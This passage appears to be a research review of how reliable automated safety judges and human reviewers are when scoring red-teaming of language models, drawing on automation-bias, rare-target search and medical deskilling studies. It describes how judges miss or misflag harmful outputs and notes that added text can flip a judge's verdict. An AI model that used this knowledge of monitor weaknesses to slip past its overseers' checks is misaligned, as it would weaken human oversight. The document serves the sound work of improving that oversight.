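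Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on 5.27 million responses. The difference between the two judges' attack success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points from one attack to another. It reached 24 points for some models, though all the models were versions of the same one. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate. They suggest that anyone who introduces a new attack or defence should check about 100 responses by hand.

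Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100. Most researchers count the attack as successful as soon as one response is flagged. Schwinn and colleagues found in one comparison that Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. People can also deliberately change a judge's verdict by adding text that leaves the harmful content in place.

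### What better judges fix

Some of these errors come from very simple judges, which a developer can replace. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a free program that runs many standard attacks on a model and reports how often each succeeds. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for refusal phrases. The researchers relabelled about 23,000 responses with Grok 4.1, a general-purpose language model. Its labels differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

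In those 22 categories, switching to Grok raised accuracy from 72% to 89% and added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. The old rules did better in four of the categories, so replacing every judge was not the best choice. Accuracy here means agreement with a third model, GPT-5.2, rather than with people. One of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5.2's labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them. If that rate holds for all the labels, Grok's agreement with a person could be anywhere from 82% to 96%.

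Judges can also do well on agents when there are changes to the computer to check. *LITMUS* (2026) tested agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek v3.2 on real operating systems. Computer science and cybersecurity students labelled 351 cases, with two students per case. The automated verdicts on what the agents wrote reached a kappa of 0.92 against the human labels. Verdicts on what the agents had done to the computer reached 0.96, probably because the system compared snapshots taken before and after, which show whether a file has disappeared, and did not have to interpret any text.

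A more capable model may still apply the wrong standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly on requests labelled by professional annotators. The judges made good use of new facts. When the researchers explained slang that appeared after the judges were trained, for example, the average score for finding unsafe requests rose by about a tenth. But when the researchers changed the definition of what was unsafe, the judges mostly kept applying their own. A developer that tightened its policy on, say, fake reviews could therefore rewrite the judge's instructions and still get labels that follow the old policy.

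Staff who read only a judge's explanations could also misunderstand why responses passed or failed, because the explanations may not match the scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested judges on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often did not match its score. They did not see this in Claude Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

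None of these audits covers the judges that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run internally on their newest models. Those judges may be considerably better, but outsiders can't tell how much better from audits of other judges.

### Harms that are hard to define

Judges agree with one another far more about some harms than about others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same 356 answers in English. Some of the answers were to requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. The rest gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made decisions about people, such as whether to hire an applicant. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

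For the violent and criminal requests, alpha was 0.90 on whether the answer was a refusal and 0.60 on whether it was safe. For advice and decisions, alpha on safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, even though any two judges gave the same label 74% of the time on average. Most judges labeled nearly all of these answers safe, so they would often have agreed even if each had chosen at random which few to label unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. A developer could report a failure rate close to zero or well above half for these answers, depending on which judge it chose.

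The researchers had no human labels, so their results measure consistency and cannot show which judge was right. But Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly made a mistake when it labelled one answer safe in English and unsafe in Hindi translation because the translation lacked warnings, since the English version lacked them too. In the examples the researchers read, this judge was better at detecting what an answer contained than what was missing.

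Finance as a subject does not seem to be what makes automated judges unreliable. In *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a Qwen model agreed with the majority of three people with graduate training in finance on about 94% of responses. It judged only whether a response gave usable help with wrongdoing, which is a much narrower question than whether ordinary financial advice is safe. Judging mental-health conversations seems closer to the broader question. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that none of three leading models could reliably grade the safety of these conversations when compared with a psychologist. That result depends on one psychologist's opinion, and the paper also presents a rival judge trained to match it.

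### People disagree too

Audits treat human labels as the correct answer, even though people make mistakes and apply different standards. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label the same 1,050 responses. One person marked 161 as harmful, the other marked 103, and Gemini marked 163. Gemini agreed with the first person on 95.4% of responses, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%.

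The judge's apparent quality depends heavily on whose labels are used. The published figures imply that Gemini's verdicts had 85% precision and 86% recall against the first person's labels, but 58% precision and 91% recall against the second person's. In an audit with only the second person's labels, more than four in ten of Gemini's flags would have counted as false alarms.

Several other audits find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had three human annotators and two automated judges score 80 examples for severity. Judges and people gave identical scores to a model's reasoning 85% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), GPT-4o-mini matched the human majority on 94% of 50 responses, and pairs of people agreed on 86% to 94%. Both samples are small, and matching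 a majority is easier than matching an individual because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks.

People disagree more on harder cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators reached a kappa of only 0.55 on prompts that a strong classifier had mislabelled. Many such cases may have no correct label until the developer writes a more precise rule. A judge that disagrees with one annotator on them may be following a different reasonable rule rather than making a mistake.

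In other cases there is a right answer and the human labeller misses it. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. In a check by Gao, two people labelled 80 responses that all contained harmful material, and in two cases a polite refusal at the start misled one of them. Adding more labellers will correct careless slips like these, but it won't help if none of them knows the subject.

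The worst judges differ from human labels far more than ordinary disagreement between people can explain. On Gao's 596 responses, Qwen2.5-3B flagged only about 16 of the 270 that most people considered harmful. But once a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, more labels of the same kind can hardly show whether it has improved.

### Labels without understanding

A developer can learn a judge's precision and recall without its own staff reading any responses. Hired labellers supplied nearly two thirds of the labels in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, and a developer could pay for all the labels in its own audit. Its staff would then know how far to trust the attack success rate, but they would have learned nothing about why the attacks worked.

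People learn more from an audit when they read the responses on which the judge and humans disagreed. By doing this, Wan and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier was passing fake news and fake reviews. From the 56% recall alone, a developer could have told that the classifier was missing a lot, but not what it was missing. Even so, the finding concerns the classifier's weaknesses rather than the model's. The developer would still have to test its staff's predictions to find out what they understand about the model.

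## Experiments on people who supervise automation

When developers audit an automated judge, they assume that the human labellers read carefully and judge independently. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this after a machine has made a first pass. Early experiments used simplified cockpits, and later ones used medical scans, tables and text. People often missed the machine's mistakes, but how often depended on what else they were doing, how rare the mistakes were, and whether they saw the machine's answer before forming their own.

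### Missed faults and wrong advice

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied.

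People who had nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was, so complacency in this experiment depended on competing work. An employee who only reads transcripts may be fairly safe from it, while one who glances at a judge's labels between meetings is closer to the people who were also flying the plane. However, the sessions lasted about half an hour, the point at which Bainbridge thought even motivated monitors lose concentration, so they are weak evidence about a full day of reading.

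In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied two kinds of error. According to Aviation Today (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Students without it did better. Those who had it missed events that it did not report (errors of omission) and followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

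The two errors affect different measures of an automated judge. A reader who approves a harmful response because the judge did not flag it inflates the judge's measured recall, and one who accepts a false alarm inflates its measured precision.

Experts make errors of commission too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each sorted 50 mammograms into categories on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

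| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion without looking at a scan would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower, and the most experienced group scored barely higher. The radiologists in that last group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

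The results compare radiologists' readings after right suggestions with their readings after wrong ones. They include no unaided readings, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans without any suggestion. Still, the gaps are very large, and more experienced radiologists were clearly more resistant to bad advice.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Letting trainees experience an aid's mistakes made them check it more but did not eliminate the problem. These findings count against the European AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias, since telling people about the bias has less effect than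 letting them see the machine fail.

Training may fail because people's errors have several causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" encourages misunderstanding, and that training and new procedures address only some of the causes. For instance, it can be reasonable to treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose 4% of responses are harmful and a judge catches 95% of them with few false alarms. Only about one in 500 of the responses it passes will be harmful, so skimming those is a sensible use of a reader's time. But a reader who skims them can't measure the judge's recall, because that requires ignoring the judge's verdicts.

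### Checking labels that a model has already written

Two experiments from 2025 are closer to the work of checking a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted several kinds of errors in them, but the workers believed an AI had extracted them.

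Workers caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what should count, although those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. They spent no longer on wrong figures than on right ones.

A judge's most important mistakes tend to be of the last kind, which involve applying a written policy to an awkward case, such as deciding whether Marjorie's monologue counts as a fake review. Recognizing a refusal, by contrast, takes little concentration. The experiment cannot show whether workers trusted the AI too much or didn't understand the rules, because everyone saw a suggested figure. Either problem would cause people to miss a judge's errors.

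Some of the expected effects did not appear. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards than those who saw three right ones. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference either, though it was only 75 pence. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it, but also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, which made their accuracy slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%). The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for workers' characteristics. A developer that asks reviewers to justify overruling a judge, but not agreeing with it, should therefore expect them to overrule it less often, whether or not the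 judge is right.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing a model's labels first affects an evaluation. In thezexperiment, 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama.

When people labeled the New York excerpts without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose about 40% of the labels it had suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Seeing the suggestions made people more confident but no faster.

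Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided human labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. An audit that shows labellers the judge's verdict before they decide could exaggerate the judge's quality just as badly.

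Adding annotators would not reveal the problem. When GPT-4's suggestions were already highlighted on the screen, the share of those suggestions that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. Someone who saw only the rise in agreement might think the labels had become more reliable.

The suggestions also changed which themes seemed common. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's labels found 19. If a judge is biased toward one category of failure, people who review its labels could conclude that the category is several times more common than they would have found on their own.

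These themes are matters of interpretation, and GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed something that the unaided annotators missed, so it is hard to say which set of labels was better. Even if the second set was better, it was no longer independent of the model, which is a problem for an audit.

### Why careful readers miss rare failures

People who look at everything themselves, without a machine's suggestions, still miss rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

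Miss rates can be much higher when targets are very rare. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The effect also appears with email. People who handled 300 simulated emails were more likely to fall for an attack when attacks made up 1% of their messages than when attacks were more common.

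Overlooked failures weaken the case for reading random transcripts. When a model fails in 2% of runs, a person reading 100 transcripts has an 87% chance of noticing at least one failure if they overlook none, and about a 76% chance if they overlook 30%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, overlooking 30% raises the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of noticing it from about 30,000 to about 43,000. People may overlook more or less in transcripts than in images, so these numbers are rough estimates.

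People's tendency to miss rare targets also makes a judge's recall harder to measure. Suppose 400 of 10,000 responses are harmful and a judge flags 300 of them, with no false alarms. Its recall is 75%, and only about 1% of the responses it passed are harmful. People who check those passed responses are doing the same kind of search in which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. If they do equally badly, they will find 70 of the 100 missed responses and estimate the judge's recall at 81%. A developer could reduce this error by mixing flagged and passed responses together and hiding the verdicts, which would make harm more common in what people read and stop them from copying the judge.

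Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found that boredom may explain much of the effect. Sixty people each looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half the displays for some people and in 10% for the others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. Someone who reads harmless transcripts for an hour is likely to lose focus too, though having a story to follow may help.

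Many remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search the same images has produced mixed results.

Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of them. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays and told the students afterwards whether and where each had contained a target. The students then found more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. Airports similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

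But in a second experiment, where people searched for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look towards shapes resembling the planted letters, not to search more thoroughly in general. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend may have the same limit. Planted fake reviews would then help staff catch fake reviews, but not notice when a model volunteers advice on making one more convincing. Staff who expect only planted failures might even become less likely to notice such advice, although Becker and colleagues did not report this effect.

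Rarity can also lead people to identify too many targets when the category is vaguely defined. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with an effect that David Levari and colleagues described in 2018. In Levari's experiments, people judged whether dots were blue, faces threatening or research proposals unethical. As clear examples became rarer, people widened the category and began to call purple dots blue and harmless proposals unethical.

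People who label harmful output have to search for suspicious passages and then judge whether each one is bad enough to fit a vague category. As a developer's models become safer, its labellers might miss a larger share of the failures and become stricter about the passages they do notice. Labels made two years apart would then be hard to compare, even if the written policy had not changed.

### When people did well

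*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The three of the nine that matched experts with familiar tasks found much weaker bias.

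This suggests that staff who know a model well may do better than the online workers in the 2025 labelling experiments. But the radiologists who read mammograms were also experts doing familiar work, and even the best of them misread more than half of the scans that came with bad suggestions. Thirteen studies with different tasks and designs are too few to establish how much expertise protects people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that how strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

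*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. It also cites evidence that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but reduce it when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. A reader has little to check if a judge only labels a response "harmful", but can decide in seconds whether the label is right if the judge also quotes the sentence about four stars and the rule it breaks.

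*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained to write criticisms of code. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also invented some. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer invented ones. Using automation to support human reading clearly improved detection, but this result doesn't show whether the reviewers would have become better or worse at finding bugs unaided.

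*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that tested other kinds of help for people judging answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. The help had no overall advantage, but showing people arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed. In the second study, people who researched the question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

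Showing readers the arguments on both sides could help with disputed labels. If they saw the first model's argument that Marjorie's monologue is a fake review alongside a second model's argument that it is harmless fiction, they would have a reason to go back to the text.

### Learning from summaries and predicting errors

All of these experiments measure whether people catch mistakes. Much less research has tested whether people can explain or predict them.

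Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary with people who followed ordinary search links (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning*, 2025). Those who read summaries gained shallower knowledge and wrote sparser, less original advice, even when the underlying facts were the same. The researchers attribute this to the summaries removing the effort of finding and combining sources. Bainbridge guessed much the same about displays that are too easy to read.

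These participants studied everyday topics, and the experiment measured the advice they wrote. A red team's summary might be better, because colleagues can design it to highlight the details that matter for prediction. Transcripts also repeat each other much more than web pages do, so reading more of them may teach less.

People judge their own learning poorly. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on people doing office tasks with a language model, in which fluent help produced a strong feeling of understanding but the least actual learning. Schroeder's annotators also felt that they understood the community better when they had seen a model's labels, but the failure rate on a comprehension check was about 12% in all groups. The check used only easy questions, so it could have missed subtler losses. If a developer surveys its staff on how well they understand a model, people who have read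 only summaries could report that they understand it well.

Seeing a model's raw answers does not guarantee good predictions either. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people whether a model had answered one question correctly and asked whether it would get another right. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people trusted them with.

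One likely reason is that people expect a model to resemble a person, for whom success on a hard problem usually means success on an easier one. This is a serious problem for the claim that reading failures builds understanding. A reader who sees a model refuse a villain and help a retired baker could infer the wrong rule, perhaps that it is more likely to help elderly characters, when the theatrical setting caused the difference. But Vafa's participants had very little evidence to judge from and no chance to learn about one model over months. Red teamers can test a hunch with another prompt within seconds.

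None of these experiments tested whether people who read transcripts of model failures predict new failures better than people who read summaries. The closest evidence suggests that contact with original material helps, but gives no reason to think it is enough without feedback on predictions.

### Minutes of inattention and months without practice

Laboratory experiments are too short to test deskilling. Participants in the 1993 flight simulator experiment spent two hours on it in total, and the workers who checked emissions figures saw ten tables for about a minute each. Most of these people also had no professional skill to lose. The experiments test attention and whether people trust a machine's answer over other evidence.

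The experiment most often linked to skill loss is reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995). People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the system failed, those who had relied on it took longer to decide and were less aware of what was happening. Endsley and Kiris name loss of skill as one possible cause of such problems in general, but they attribute the loss of awareness in their experiment mainly to the change from active to passive work. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

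*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) followed this up by testing different ways to divide the work between a person and a computer. People recovered from a failure less well when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. For a red team, this is a reason to have staff write some attacks themselves rather than approve ones a model wrote. This could help even on the first day, before anyone's skills have faded.

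Developers should respond differently to lapses and to skill loss. Someone who missed a failure through inattention may find it after a break or when a colleague asks for a second look, but a person who has lost the skill, or never had it, will still see nothing wrong after reading the same transcript carefully. The inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled, which suggests that a red team hired after automation would be a weaker check on its judge. But those radiologists had not lost skills through automation, so their results cannot show how fast an experienced team would decline.

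The cockpit experiments are a fairly good match for supervising an agent while it runs, since in both cases the process continues while the person has other work to do. They are a poor match for reading transcripts afterwards.

Reading scans is closer to that work, because experts examine one finished case at a time and most cases are normal. But labellers get less of the feedback that builds skill, because they may never find out whether they were right about a borderline response, whereas a biopsy can eventually show whether a radiologist was right about a cancer.

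The labelling experiments are the closest match, but their conversation excerpts averaged only 592 characters, about 100 words. A coding agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of words and contain a single unauthorised command. Its reader is searching for a rare target within one document, and will probably depend on a model to narrow the search.

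## Skills and error rates after automation in medicine, aviation and content moderation

Doctors, pilots and content moderators have worked with automation for months or years, much longer than any of the laboratory experiments lasted. Studies of their work usually measure either output quality, which is how well people and machines do the job together, or retained skill, which is how well people do it with the machine switched off. One can improve while the other declines. For example, a hospital might find more cancers while its doctors get worse at finding them unaided. Gan and Gan's economic model predicts a similar pattern for an organisation whose automated checker improves.

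An AI developer depends on output quality every day, but depends on the skills its staff have retained mainly when its automated judge breaks down or a model fails in a way the judge was not set up to recognise.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying on AI. Few researchers have measured whether this happens. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find them.

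Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool was then active on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared only the unaided examinations. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The margin of error puts the fall between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

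This is a direct measure of retained skill, taken from ordinary work. But a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because other things changed at these clinics too. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors do most of their looking.

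The patients seen after the change were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex hardly affected the result, but the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season as another possible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

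The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. With the tool on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below their original 28.4% without it. Such tools had raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in 20 earlier randomised trials, so if the doctors had lost only some unaided skill, they should have done at least as well with the tool as they used to do without it. Across all 1,382 later examinations, with and without AI, the rate was about 24%, so output quality apparently fell along with skill. The doctors might have become so inattentive that the tool could not make up for it, but rushed examinations or healthier patients would explain the pattern at least as well.

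The fall was also very uneven. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. These figures imply that the women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. A group that starts unusually high tends to drift back towards the average anyway, a possibility Budzyń and colleagues mention for the clinics with the highest starting rates. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations, but they were too rare to rule out a small change.

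When other doctors wrote to the journal about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. That seems right. The result is a good reason to test for deskilling elsewhere, but it is not a reliable guide to how large the effect would be.

### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and an adenoma is one type.)

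| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced group's average was higher in the last phase, but the gain almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the group's weaker detectors did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase, which raised the average.

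This is only partly reassuring. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study about 17 months longer by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the tool and may have paid it little attention, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it.

The Norwegian and Polish results might also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. The two teams also counted different things. The Norwegian count left out everything under 5 millimetres, so it would not have picked up the same decline if the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas.

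A third study is consistent with the Norwegian one. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, none of the doctors were beginners, and doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons.

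If the loss is real but temporary, it looks more like a lapse of attention than the deskilling Bainbridge feared. A doctor who expects software to draw a box around each polyp may search less actively on days without it, then recover the habit within weeks. An AI developer could see the same effect if it switched off its judge for a day and asked staff to label transcripts unaided. A poor score might mean that staff had lost the ability, or only that they needed more than a day to readjust. Testing them again a month later would help distinguish the two.

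Doctors may also use the attention that AI frees for something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". With AI pointing out polyps, a doctor might put more effort into seeing the whole bowel clearly. Van de Sande and colleagues see no harm in this as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Staff at an AI developer might similarly stop labelling and spend the time inventing attacks. They would get worse at labelling but could well learn more about the model.

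### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The strongest evidence on output quality comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

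*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with no significant rise in false positives.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, because finding more cancers does not prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that screening failed to detect and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This 12% reduction reflects a difference of only about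 82 women against 93, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show, and did show, that screening with AI was not appreciably worse than screening without it.

Epocrates gives the sensitivity, which is the medical name for recall, as 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It comes from the same counts:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

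With AI, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. The percentage rises with every extra cancer a programme finds, including any that would never have caused harm. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light during the trial's follow-up without AI. Some might have grown slowly enough to be found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The panel thought the benefit was real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval cancers in the AI group were also less often large or invasive.

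These results look much better than those of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which bad suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But a useful screening tool should be wrong much less often than the suggestions in that experiment were, so radiologists can trust it too much and still find more cancers with it than without it.

MASAI is good evidence for letting a machine decide which cases need a second reader. It provides little evidence about removing the first reader, because a radiologist still looked at every scan. An AI developer that copied the design would have one person read every response in its red-teaming tests and a second person read those that the automated judge flagged as doubtful, which is far less automation than most developers already use.

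Screening programmes also learn of some missed cases when a patient notices a lump and a registry links the diagnosis to the old scan. When a judge passes a harmful response in a test, the developer learns of the miss only if somebody reads the archived response or users run into the same failure after release.

MASAI also cannot show whether the radiologists became less skilled. Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike except in how radiologists read their scans, so a reliable difference in results must come from the reading. But the researchers did not randomly assign the radiologists. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, any loss of skill would have affected the standard group too, making AI look better than it was.

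Budzyń and colleagues suspect this happened in trials of colonoscopy. During the months when the Polish clinics alternated between working with and without AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without. Both rates were lower than the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, but anyone who saw only those months would conclude that AI probably helped. To test for deskilling properly, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to use AI and later test all of them without it. An AI developer could test its red team in the same way.

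### What airline pilots kept

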